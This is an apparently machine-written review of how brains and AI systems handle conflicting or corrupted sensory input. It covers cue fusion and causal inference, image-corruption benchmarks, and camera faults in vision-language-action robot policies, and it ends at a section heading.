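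*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (2026) compared brain scans of 475 infants with those of 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. In blind adults, activity in the visual cortex is more strongly correlated with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in areas for hearing, touch and movement, while sighted adults show the opposite pattern. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, which suggests that sight changes an early pattern that blindness partly preserves. This supports Makin and Krakauer's view that the connections were there already. But correlated activity can't show what an area computes, so the finding doesn't address Xiao and colleagues' point about language and arithmetic.

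### Crossed nerves and prism goggles

Roger Sperry, a psychobiologist at Caltech, described a much less flexible nervous system in 1957. He cut the optic nerves of frogs and fish where they cross and joined them so that each eye grew connections to the wrong side of the brain. When a fly appeared on a frog's left, the frog struck at the matching point on its right. In the terms used for agents, this is a pure swap, because no information was lost and the points within each eye's view kept their normal relation to each other. The frogs never corrected the error, even though every failed strike gave them evidence of it.

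Rats also failed to adapt to crossed nerves. Sperry's group routed the nerves of a rat's left hind foot into its right one in the fourth week after birth. A shock to the right foot then made the rat pull back its left, and prolonged retraining didn't change this. In another experiment, Nancy Miner cut a flap of skin from a tadpole's trunk, turned it 180 degrees and put it back. After the tadpole became a frog, tickling the displaced skin on its back made it scratch its belly.

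Sperry proposed that each nerve fibre has a chemical identity that determines where it connects. A fibre from one point on the retina finds the matching point in the brain, even after a surgeon has tangled the fibres together. Skin gives an identity to the fibres that grow into it, so skin from the belly keeps triggering reflexes suited to the belly. The animal's successes and failures play no part in forming these connections. Sperry thought learning was mostly confined to the highest centres of the brain, especially the cortex.

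This may explain why a ferret copes with the apparently greater disruption. Its visual signals reached a young cortex that organised itself around whatever input arrived, while the frog's went to circuits that assigned each fibre a fixed origin. The comparison is loose, since the species, operations and tasks all differ. Still, it helps distinguish whether the signals contain enough information to correct an error from whether the animal has a mechanism that would use it.

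People can adapt to some sensory errors. Prism goggles shift the wearer's whole view to one side, and at first the wearer reaches too far to that side. The error shrinks over a few dozen reaches. When the goggles come off, the wearer misses in the opposite direction for a while. This after-effect shows that the wearer has learned a new mapping from sight to movement and has to unlearn it, because someone who was only aiming to one side on purpose could stop at once.

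People take longer to adapt to an upside-down view. In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton wore an inverting lens for eight days and gradually learned to move about with it. People's movements adapt more reliably than how things look to them, and later wearers of such goggles have disagreed about whether the world ever comes to look upright.

Adult ferrets can also relearn to locate sounds after one ear is blocked. The blockage disturbs the comparison between the ears that an animal uses to locate a sound, but with training a ferret recovers much of its accuracy. Lohse, Bajo and King (2018), in *Development, organization and plasticity of auditory circuits*, count this among the evidence that the mature brain can adapt to altered hearing. Ferrets do not relearn properly when experimenters silence neurons in the primary auditory cortex (A1) during the task, so the recovery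 depends on activity there. Adult animals can therefore still correct for a changed input, at least when the change is modest and they get practice.

### Combining two measurements of one thing

In all these cases, the animal has one main source of information, whose meaning has changed. But often two senses measure the same thing and give slightly different estimates because both are noisy. The best response is then to combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

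Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity *s*. Their readings x₁ and x₂ have independent random errors that average zero, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Take a weighted average:

ŝ = w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

Its variance, which measures how far it typically strays from the truth, is

Var(ŝ) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, and so

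w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each reading gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. Putting this *w* back into the variance gives

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

where σ is the standard deviation of the combined estimate. It is always smaller than σ₁ and σ₂, so even a poor second sensor helps a little. People often come close to this ideal when the discrepancy between their senses is small, as Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, note in their review.

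The formula goes badly wrong when the two readings don't describe the same thing. Imagine a vehicle with two rangefinders pointed at the road ahead. One reads 10.0 m with σ₁ = 0.1 m, and the other reads 14.0 m with σ₂ = 0.2 m. The inverse variances are 100 and 25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is

0.8 × 10.0 + 0.2 × 14.0 = 10.8 m

with a standard deviation of 1/√125, or about 0.09 m.

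This answer has a small stated uncertainty, but it is far from both readings, by eight of the first sensor's standard deviations and sixteen of the second's. If both sensors worked, the difference between their readings would have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22 m. The 4 m difference is about eighteen times that. The calculated σ doesn't reflect this disagreement because its formula doesn't contain the readings. It would still be 0.09 m if both sensors had read exactly 10.0.

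The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the assumption that both readings measure the same quantity. The first rangefinder may be measuring the distance to a cyclist and the second the distance to a wall behind, or one of them may have failed. An observer that always fuses its inputs, which is called forced fusion, cannot account for either possibility.

### Inferring whether two signals share a cause

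A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice coming from the puppet because its mouth moves in time with the words. If the puppet were on the far side of the theatre, the illusion would fail. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) modelled an observer who infers whether a sight and a sound come from the same source or from separate ones.

The model's observer sees a flash at position x_V and hears a tone at position x_A, both with random error. There may be one cause (C = 1), so that flash and tone come from the same place, or two causes (C = 2), each with a position of its own. Before either signal arrives, the observer gives a common cause the probability p_common. Bayes' rule then gives

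P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) = p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) p_common / [ p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) p_common + p(x_V, x_A | C = 2)(1 − p_common) ]

The term p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) is the chance of receiving this pair of signals from one source. It shrinks quickly as the signals move apart, because a wide gap is easy to produce with two separate sources but requires an unusually large error with one.

The observer then works out where the sound came from under each hypothesis. With one cause, the best estimate ŝ_A,C=1 combines both signals by inverse variance. With two, ŝ_A,C=2 ignores the flash. (Both also lean towards straight ahead, where the observer expects most things to be.) The final estimate weights the two by their probabilities:

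ŝ_A = P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) ŝ_A,C=1 + [1 − P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A)] ŝ_A,C=2

This averaging minimises the expected squared error. Forced fusion is the case where p_common is 1, and complete segregation of the senses is the case where it is 0.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen people. Each trial presented a flash, a burst of noise or both for 35 milliseconds, at any of five positions from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. The person then pressed keys to report where each had been. The researchers fitted the model's four parameters to these answers. The typical error was 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing, the expected spread of positions around straight ahead was 12.3 degrees, and p_common was 0.28.

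Putting those values into the equations shows how the model behaves. In the table, the flash always appears straight ahead, at 0 degrees.

| Position at which the ear registers the sound | Probability of a common cause | Estimate without the flash | Estimate with the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.37 | 3.2° | 2.1° |
| 10° | 0.31 | 6.4° | 4.6° |
| 20° | 0.14 | 12.8° | 11.2° |
| 30° | 0.03 | 19.2° | 18.8° |

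The flash shifts the perceived location of the sound toward itself by about 1.1 degrees in the first row, 1.8 in the second and 1.6 in the third, but by only half a degree in the last. A forced-fusion observer would place all four sounds within about 1.5 degrees of the flash, because vision is much more precise than hearing.

The causal inference model accounted for 97% of the variance in the pooled answers, and forced fusion for 56%. The causal inference model did almost as well when Körding and colleagues fitted it to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Complete segregation fitted the data better than forced fusion did. Its average log likelihood was only 25 below that of causal inference, while forced fusion's was 311 below. The experiment is therefore overwhelming evidence that people don't always fuse signals, and good but weaker evidence that they combine them as the causal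 inference model describes.

In an earlier experiment, people also reported whether the light and sound had one cause. When they reported two causes, they tended to place the sound too far from the light, as if the light had repelled it. The model reproduces this with few parameters and without any repulsion. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. If the person hears the sound too far to the right on one trial, the two signals seem close and the person infers one cause. The trials on which the person infers two causes are therefore mostly those where they heard the sound too far to the left. Sorting the trials by the number of causes inferred produces the apparent repulsion.

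The same reasoning applies to the rangefinders. If separate objects could be anywhere within a range of 50 m, readings of 10.0 and 10.3 m are about 36 times as likely under one common cause as under two, so the observer should fuse them. Readings of 10.0 and 14.0 m are more than 10⁶⁷ times as likely under two causes as under one, so no reasonable prior belief could justify the fused estimate of 10.8 m. The observer would keep 10.0 and 14.0 m as separate estimates, but it still wouldn't know whether there are two objects or one broken sensor, or which sensor is broken. To work that out, it would also need the hypothesis that a reading may have no cause in the world, and some idea of how each sensor tends to fail.

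### Later tests of the model

Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, repeated the sound-and-light task with five people in a brain scanner. Causal inference explained 82.4% of the variance in their answers, against 60.7% for forced fusion and 79.1% for segregation, so segregation again came close. The scans also showed activity corresponding to each of the model's estimates. Activity in the visual and auditory areas mostly matched the separate estimates. One part of the parietal cortex, further along the processing path, mostly matched the fused estimate, and a part in front of it matched the final mixture. However, none of these areas carried only one kind of estimate, and five people is a small sample.

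The causal inference model has been harder to confirm for the sense of self-motion. People judge which way they are moving partly by sight and partly by the inner ear and the forces on the body. In an earlier study, a group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics found that people combined the two kinds of information however much they disagreed, contrary to the model. The group then tested longer movements. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Heading Estimation*, De Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff (2017) moved seventeen people in a simulator while showing them visual motion in directions up to 90 degrees away from the real one. Causal inference fitted fourteen of them best, and a model that keeps the senses separate fitted the other three best.

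De Winkel and colleagues suggest that people tolerate a mismatch better when movements are brief. For five participants, the model fit better when the prior probability of a common cause could vary with the length of the movement. In three of those, the median of that probability fell from 0.96 for two-second movements to 0.11 for six-second ones. This would reconcile the two studies, but it also exposes a weakness in the theory. If the probability can take any value, the model can fit fusion, segregation or anything between them, so a good fit after the fact is less convincing than a correct prediction of how tolerant a person will be in a new situation.

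Most versions of the causal inference model assume that sensory noise is the same everywhere and that expected positions follow a bell curve. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 trials from each of fifteen people and estimated both shapes from the data. Noise was lowest straight ahead and rose towards the sides before levelling off. The expected positions had a narrow central peak with broad tails. Noise was also higher when sight and sound came together than when either came alone, which complicates any account that predicts how people combine the two senses from measurements of each alone. The model's central idea survives these corrections, but claims that people are "optimal" depend on assumptions that were partly wrong.

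It is also unclear whether the brain calculates the probability that two signals have a common cause. Liu, Huang and Zeng describe networks that learn from paired signals to pull estimates together when the gap between them is small and leave them apart when it is large, yet no part of the network represents that probability. Neurons in the premotor and parietal cortex of macaques track how strongly the animal combines sight with its sense of its own arm, which favours an explicit calculation, but few experiments so far have interfered with those neurons.

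The same judgement may determine when the senses adjust to each other. If people repeatedly see a light slightly to one side of a sound, they continue to mislocate sounds in that direction after the light has gone, much like the after-effect of wearing prism goggles. Liu, Huang and Zeng propose that this happens mainly when the brain attributes both signals to one source, because a mismatch means that one of the senses needs correcting only if the source is the same. This rule would help with sudden faults, since the rangefinder that jumps to 14 m would be left out of the estimate and would not disturb the calibration of the other. A rangefinder that drifted by a centimetre a day would be more dangerous, because each new discrepancy would look like ordinary noise and the healthy sensor could gradually adjust to match the faulty one.

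## How much do noise, blur and moved cameras cost?

Researchers measure robustness by testing a trained system on normal inputs and on inputs they have damaged in a known way, then comparing the scores. Ranking systems by their score on damaged inputs can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much their score dropped. Suppose a dirty lens cuts one robot policy from 98% of tasks completed to 60%, and another from 70% to 55%. The first is the better one to buy because it still completes more tasks, but the second depends less on a clean image because it lost only 15 percentage points, compared with 38 for the first.

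### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for many later tests. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard test in which a network has to name the main object in each picture, and applied fifteen kinds of corruption:

- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
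- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- four effects of weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- four digital distortions (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 damaged versions of the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich called the set ImageNet-C and asked researchers not to train on it, because they wanted to know how networks handle damage that was not in their training data.

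Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(*s*, *c*) is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = [E(1, *c*) + … + E(5, *c*)] / [E_AlexNet(1, *c*) + … + E_AlexNet(5, *c*)]

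The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Here is a calculation for one corruption, with invented error rates:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer network | 24% | 34% | 44% | 54% | 69% | 79% | 280 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 54% | 64% | 74% | 84% | 94% | 370 |

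The corruption error is 280/370, or 76%, so the newer network makes about a quarter fewer mistakes. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's clean error at every severity. That gives (280 − 5 × 24) / (370 − 5 × 44) = 160/150, or 107%. Corruption adds slightly more mistakes to the newer network than to AlexNet, so the newer network's lower total is due entirely to its lower clean error.

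In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks had become much more accurate, but with almost no change in relative robustness. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption errors ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

Scores have improved a great deal since then. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), a vision network trained on unlabelled images, reached an mCE of 28.2. But individual corruptions still reduce accuracy noticeably. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowers the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used network that matches images to text, by 9.4%.

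*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to vision-language models, with 49 corruptions and a newer reference model in place of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B did best on one set of questions about images, making 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. InternVL3.5-14B did best on a harder set, making 85.0% as many. These figures aren't comparable to DINOv2's 28.2, because the tasks and the reference model differ.

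### What clean accuracy predicts

A network that makes few mistakes on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones too. This is partly because the mCE counts all mistakes, not just those the corruption caused. In *VLM-RobustBench*, models with high clean accuracy tended to have a low mCE, but the ranking changed when each model's loss from corruption was compared with how much it had gained from seeing the image. So clean accuracy predicts how many corrupted images a model will get right fairly well, but is a poor guide to how much corruption will lower its performance.

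A good score on artificially corrupted images is also a poor guide to how a network will handle unaltered photographs that differ from the training set in other ways. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, looking for networks that did better on new kinds of photograph than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial corruption brought little or no such advantage. Training on larger and more varied data helped most.

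One likely reason is that an artificial corruption changes the pixels by a formula but leaves the objects, the angle and the composition alone. A network can learn to handle noise by relying less on fine texture, but this won't help it recognise a chair lying on its side. Robustness may not even carry over between similar corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network from other types.

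*MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar tests for driving systems that combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Hao and colleagues tested six systems that detect objects and four that map the road under sixteen kinds of corruption, some affecting the cameras, some the lidar and some both. Bad weather and failed sensors substantially reduced accuracy. These tests measured only perception and did not use the results to steer a car, whereas a robot arm also has to act on what it perceives.

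### Seven changes to a robot's task

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models now complete 99% of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took 40 of these tasks and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | What varies | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, swings 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees | 1,599 |
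| Starting pose | the arm's joints begin at different angles | 1,550 |
| Instruction | a language model rewrites the wording | 1,537 |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the walls, floor and table | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | motion, Gaussian, zoom or glass blur, or fog | 1,601 |
| Layout | extra objects appear, or the target is somewhere else | 1,525 |

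This benchmark's "sensor noise" category contains no random grain, so its score measures performance under blur and fog. In the camera category, the camera on the robot's wrist stays in its original position.

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their test models could solve, which left 10,030. This filtering makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of disturbed tasks. They sorted the remaining tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four models succeeded, with level 5 for tasks that none of them could do.

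It also explains why two sets of figures are in circulation. OpenVLA, an early VLA from 2024, scored 1.1% under camera changes and 19.3% under noise on the original candidates, but 0.8% and 15.2% on the final benchmark. Later papers mostly quote the final figures, and the table below uses them too. Its first four rows come from Fei and colleagues, the next five from *ΔWAM* (2026) and the last from *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

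| Model | Unchanged tasks | Camera | Noise | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 39.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 79.0 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 16.4 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 62.7 | 71.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 92.7 | 82.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
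| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.4 | 87.8 |
| CogACT2 | 99.4 | – | – | 94.6 |

OpenVLA completes three quarters of the unchanged tasks, but only about 13 of the 1,599 with a moved camera. It uses only the outside camera, so it has no second view when that camera moves. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. It scored 10.4% under camera changes, while a comparable version with both cameras scored 55.6%.

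Above about 95%, an ordinary LIBERO score is almost useless for predicting how well a model will do after someone bumps its camera. Fast-WAM does slightly better than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks but 34 points worse on the changed ones.

A model can also have a high total but a weak camera score. ΔWAM, a world-action model from October 2026, has a reported total of 87.8% and the best noise score in the table, but it completes only 60.9% of the tasks with a moved camera. The reported total looks too high, because weighting the model's seven category scores by the number of tasks gives 82.8%, which would put it behind π0.5. ΔWAM does much worse with a moved camera on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, where it completes 92.2% of the unchanged tasks, 78.8% with noise and 19.1% with a moved camera. The best camera score in that comparison is π0.5's 45.6%.

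Not every model has this weakness. *Leap-VLA* (2026) scores 69.2% overall and 77.2% under camera changes. A version of the model ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* (2026) completes 65.7% of the camera tasks, and even fewer (60.8%) when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose.

Small differences between models on this benchmark probably don't mean much. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of π0 that scored 61.0% under camera changes, compared with 13.8% originally. The models' training data also differ, and extra training that included varied camera views raised one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera tasks.

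Real faults may also occur together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair. If a moved camera left 60% of the successes and blur left 80%, two independent effects would leave 48%. They consistently found fewer successes than independence would predict, so combining results from single-fault tests will tend to make a robot look safer than it is.

### Which camera moved

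The LIBERO-Plus camera scores cover only the outside camera. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested both cameras in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*. They first had to reproduce the published scores, which took some care because two undocumented settings changed OpenVLA's success rate by 20 percentage points. They then ran 120 episodes in each condition, again in simulation.

Turning the wrist camera by 10 degrees reduced π0.5's successes from 108 to 63, a loss of about 40%. It had 83 successes at 5 degrees and 23 at 20 degrees. With the same 10-degree turn, X-VLA's successes went from 116 to 113, a difference well within chance.

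But turning the outside camera by 10 degrees cut X-VLA's successes from 116 to 10. Turning it by just 2 degrees cut them to 101, and sliding it 10 centimetres halved them. A test with the wrist camera alone would have made X-VLA look almost unaffected by moved cameras. Hwang and colleagues did not run the outside-camera test on π0.5.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, fill that gap. They changed eleven properties of the robot's hardware, each at five severities, and tested nine models. These are the average success rates over all severities:

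| Model | No change | Outside camera turned | Outside camera moved | Wrist camera displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 32.9% | 29.5% | 82.3% |

Hwang and colleagues found the same contrast in their tests, but X-VLA did succeed somewhat less often when Cui and colleagues both turned the wrist camera by up to 15 degrees and slid it by up to 3 centimetres. The two models probably depend on different cameras, X-VLA mostly on the outside view and π0.5 more on the wrist. Neither team examined the inside of the networks to check.

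Moving the outside camera was the most harmful of the eleven changes. At the middle severity, it reduced the average success rate of eight models from 93% to 45%. Random noise in the arm's reported position had no measurable effect at that severity. Cui and colleagues also corrupted the reported position completely for OpenVLA-OFT, which still completed 97% of one set of tasks, presumably because the images showed the arm. The controller that drives the motors still had the true readings in these tests. When the researchers also added 2 centimetres of noise to the controller's own estimate, success fell from 96% to 47%.

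### Why moving a camera can hurt more than blurring it

A moved camera, unlike a frozen one, gives a sharp and current image, in which a person could easily find the bowl. But the policy has learned which movement goes with which image, and that relation holds only for the old camera position.

If a camera one metre from the bowl is turned by 10 degrees, the bowl shifts in the image as far as if it had moved 17.6 centimetres across the table (100 × tan 10°). A policy that has learned to reach for a place in the image will miss by roughly that much, and the simulated arm's gripper opens only about 8 centimetres. A 2-degree turn shifts the bowl by 3.5 centimetres. With that error, the policy might still pick up a bowl but fail with an object that needs a precise grip. Blur, in contrast, spreads the bowl's edges about equally in opposite directions and leaves its centre where it was, so the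 policy's estimate of the bowl's position becomes less precise but stays centred on the right place.

If the camera moves around the table as well, directions change too, and "left in the image" is no longer the arm's left. Feedback can partly make up for this. A gripper that moves the full distance to the target, but φ degrees off course, ends up at 2 sin(φ/2) times its starting distance from the target. For an error of 15 degrees the factor is 0.26, so a gripper that starts 30 centimetres away and uses a new image for each attempt misses by 7.8 centimetres on the first, 2.0 on the second and 0.5 on the third. A policy that often takes new images could therefore tolerate a moderate error in direction that would make a policy using only one image miss.

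In a similar experiment, Hwang and colleagues left the images unchanged but rotated the frame in which the arm carried out its commands, so every movement went off at an angle. With a 15-degree rotation, π0.5's successes fell from 108 to 25 when it made fifty movements between camera images. It succeeded 83 times when it got a new image every ten movements. Cancelling the rotation exactly restored all 108 successes. A wrong relation between image and movement is therefore enough to cause this kind of failure.

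The rotation hardly affected X-VLA, which succeeded 114 times. X-VLA outputs target positions, whereas π0.5 outputs small movements relative to the current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error. This would also fit X-VLA's collapse when the outside camera turned. If the model gets the bowl's position wrong, the target is wrong too, and the arm keeps correcting toward the wrong place.

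Models that take the geometry into account tend to handle moved cameras better. CogACT2 predicts movements relative to the camera rather than the robot's base, so the relation between image and movement can stay the same when the camera moves, provided the system knows the camera's position. Liang and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of coordinates in training lowered performance. They also changed the training data in other ways, so CogACT2's total of 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus can't be attributed to the coordinates alone. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 lost 16.0 points on a two-armed benchmark when the camera positions were unfamiliar, while a model designed for changeable cameras lost 0.8.

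These results don't show that a moved camera is always worse than blur. Degrees of rotation and widths of blur have no common unit, so a benchmark with gentler camera movements and thicker fog would produce a different ranking. NORA and OpenVLA fail under both moved cameras and blur.

Geometric correction also has limits, because warping an image can put the pixels roughly back where they belong but can't recover parts of the scene the camera no longer sees, such as one side of a bowl. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes WACO, a system that estimates how the camera has moved and warps the image back towards the original view. In one training run, it failed only 101 of the 1,599 camera tasks in LIBERO-Plus. In 49 of those failures, WACO had estimated the movement accurately and applied the correction, and 38 of those 49 involved the widest camera swings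 around the scene.

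## What does a robot do when a camera goes dark, freezes or contradicts another?

A frozen camera, unlike one that has been moved, doesn't show the robot what is happening now, and even a very simple robot can fail badly as a result.

Suppose a robot on a rail is 10 units from its goal. At each step it reads the remaining gap and moves 20% of it. With live readings, the gap shrinks from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, so the robot slows down as it gets close. If the reading freezes at 10, the robot moves 2 units at every step.

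| Step | Position with live readings | Position with the reading frozen at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 20 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 40 |

The robot with the frozen reading reaches the goal after step 5, keeps going, and is 30 units past it by step 20. It also approaches at full speed, passing the point 1 unit from the goal at 2 units per step, whereas with live readings it would move only 0.2 units per step there.

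If the sensor instead goes dead and the software records the gap to the goal as zero, the robot computes a move of zero and stays 10 units short. A tally of completed tasks would count both robots as failures, but only the one with the frozen reading would hit anything behind the goal.

The length of the freeze matters too. After *k* frozen steps the gap is 10 − 2*k*, so the robot ends up farther from the goal than it started only if the freeze lasts more than ten steps. A three-step freeze leaves it 4 units away, closer than the 5.1 units it would reach with live readings. A robot told to "go to position 10" rather than "move 2 units" could repeat that command forever without overshooting.

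### Black and frozen images in two robot models

Suh and colleagues tested how two robot policies, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia, respond when a camera fails. Each policy controlled a simulated arm on LIBERO tasks, using an outside camera and a wrist camera. One camera went black or froze while the other kept working.

Some faults began at the start of the episode and others shortly after the gripper closed. Suh and colleagues also trained each model twice, once with proprioception (the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of its two fingers) and once without. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the fault was present from the start, with each figure based on 450 episodes.

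| Model | Proprioception | No fault | Outside camera black | Outside camera frozen | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | yes | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 | no | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | yes | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | no | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An outdated image was at least as harmful as no image in every comparison, and usually much more harmful. This is probably because a frozen frame gives the robot information about the bowl that was right at first but becomes increasingly wrong, whereas a black frame gives it none.

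The robot's commands are consistent with this account. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of the commands with those from a run without the fault, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With π0.5's wrist camera frozen, the median was 1.00 over the first 20 steps and −0.10 in steps 50 to 79. With the same camera black, the median fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Some of the later divergence is unavoidable, because an arm in a different position needs different commands. Blackout also made the gripper switch between opening and closing more often than usual. Without proprioception, a black wrist image often made the gripper start closing at the beginning of the episode.

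Faults that began after the gripper had closed were often less harmful. On one set of tasks, π0.5 with proprioception completed 77.3% with a black wrist camera and 69.3% with a frozen one, but only 6.7% when the outside camera froze. Once the gripper holds the bowl, the robot probably has little use for the wrist view, but it still has to find the plate.

### Similar scores, different damage

For the physical consequences, Suh and colleagues used 150 episodes per condition. These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception and a wrist-camera fault from the start:

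| Measure | No fault | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Steps with contact with something other than the target or table | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes in which another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Episodes with a force above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

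Both faults ruin the robot's performance, and freezing is only somewhat worse by the measure in the first row. But freezing disturbed other objects in eight times as many episodes as blackout, and it produced sustained force of a kind that blackout never did. A hundred newtons is about the weight of 10 kilograms. The disturbed objects are clearer evidence of effects on the surroundings than the force measurement, which includes the arm pressing against itself, so some of the high-force episodes may not have involved the surroundings.

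The contrast was even starker for GR00T. It completed 8.0% of tasks with a black wrist camera and none with a frozen one, but a joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with the black camera and 82.0% with the frozen one.

The excessive speeds take time to develop. When the wrist camera fault began after the gripper had closed, π0.5 showed no difference between blackout and freezing in the first 50 steps (2.5 seconds). As on the rail, longer freezes are more dangerous.

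Robots drop objects more often when a camera goes dark than when it freezes. Suh and colleagues counted a drop when the gripper lost an object it had lifted and the object fell more than 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. With a wrist-camera fault after the grasp and no proprioception, π0.5 dropped its object in 28.7% of episodes under blackout and 6.7% under freezing. For GR00T the figures were 42.7% and 6.7%. A frozen image from just after the grasp still shows an object between the fingers, which would explain why the policy keeps the gripper closed, although the same image can mislead it about where to move the arm.

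Some repairs that Suh and colleagues tried raised the success rate but also increased contact with other objects, so a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a safer robot.

### What proprioception restores

Proprioception reduced the drops under wrist-camera blackout from 28.7% to 4.0% for π0.5 and from 42.7% to 6.7% for GR00T. With proprioception, the remaining difference between blackout and freezing was too small to distinguish from chance.

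But proprioception contains nothing about the bowl. To separate the effect of seeing the robot from that of seeing the objects, Suh and colleagues deleted things from one camera's picture while leaving them in the simulated world:

| Deleted from the picture | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, from the outside view | 50.7% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
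| Robot, from the wrist view | 49.3% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Objects, from the outside view | 42.0% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Objects, from the wrist view | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Proprioception replaces much of the information from seeing the robot, but it doesn't improve task success when the objects vanish from the wrist view, even though the outside camera still shows all of them. A second camera is therefore not automatically a backup. Both cameras always work in ordinary training, so little in that training teaches the policy to use one in place of the other.

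Proprioception can still make a failure gentler. When the objects were missing from the wrist view, it cut π0.5's contact with other things from 12.6% to 9.5% of steps. But when the wrist camera froze, proprioception raised that contact from 12.6% to 19.5% of steps. The publicly released version of π0.5 for LIBERO doesn't use proprioception.

### Stale and missing views in six models

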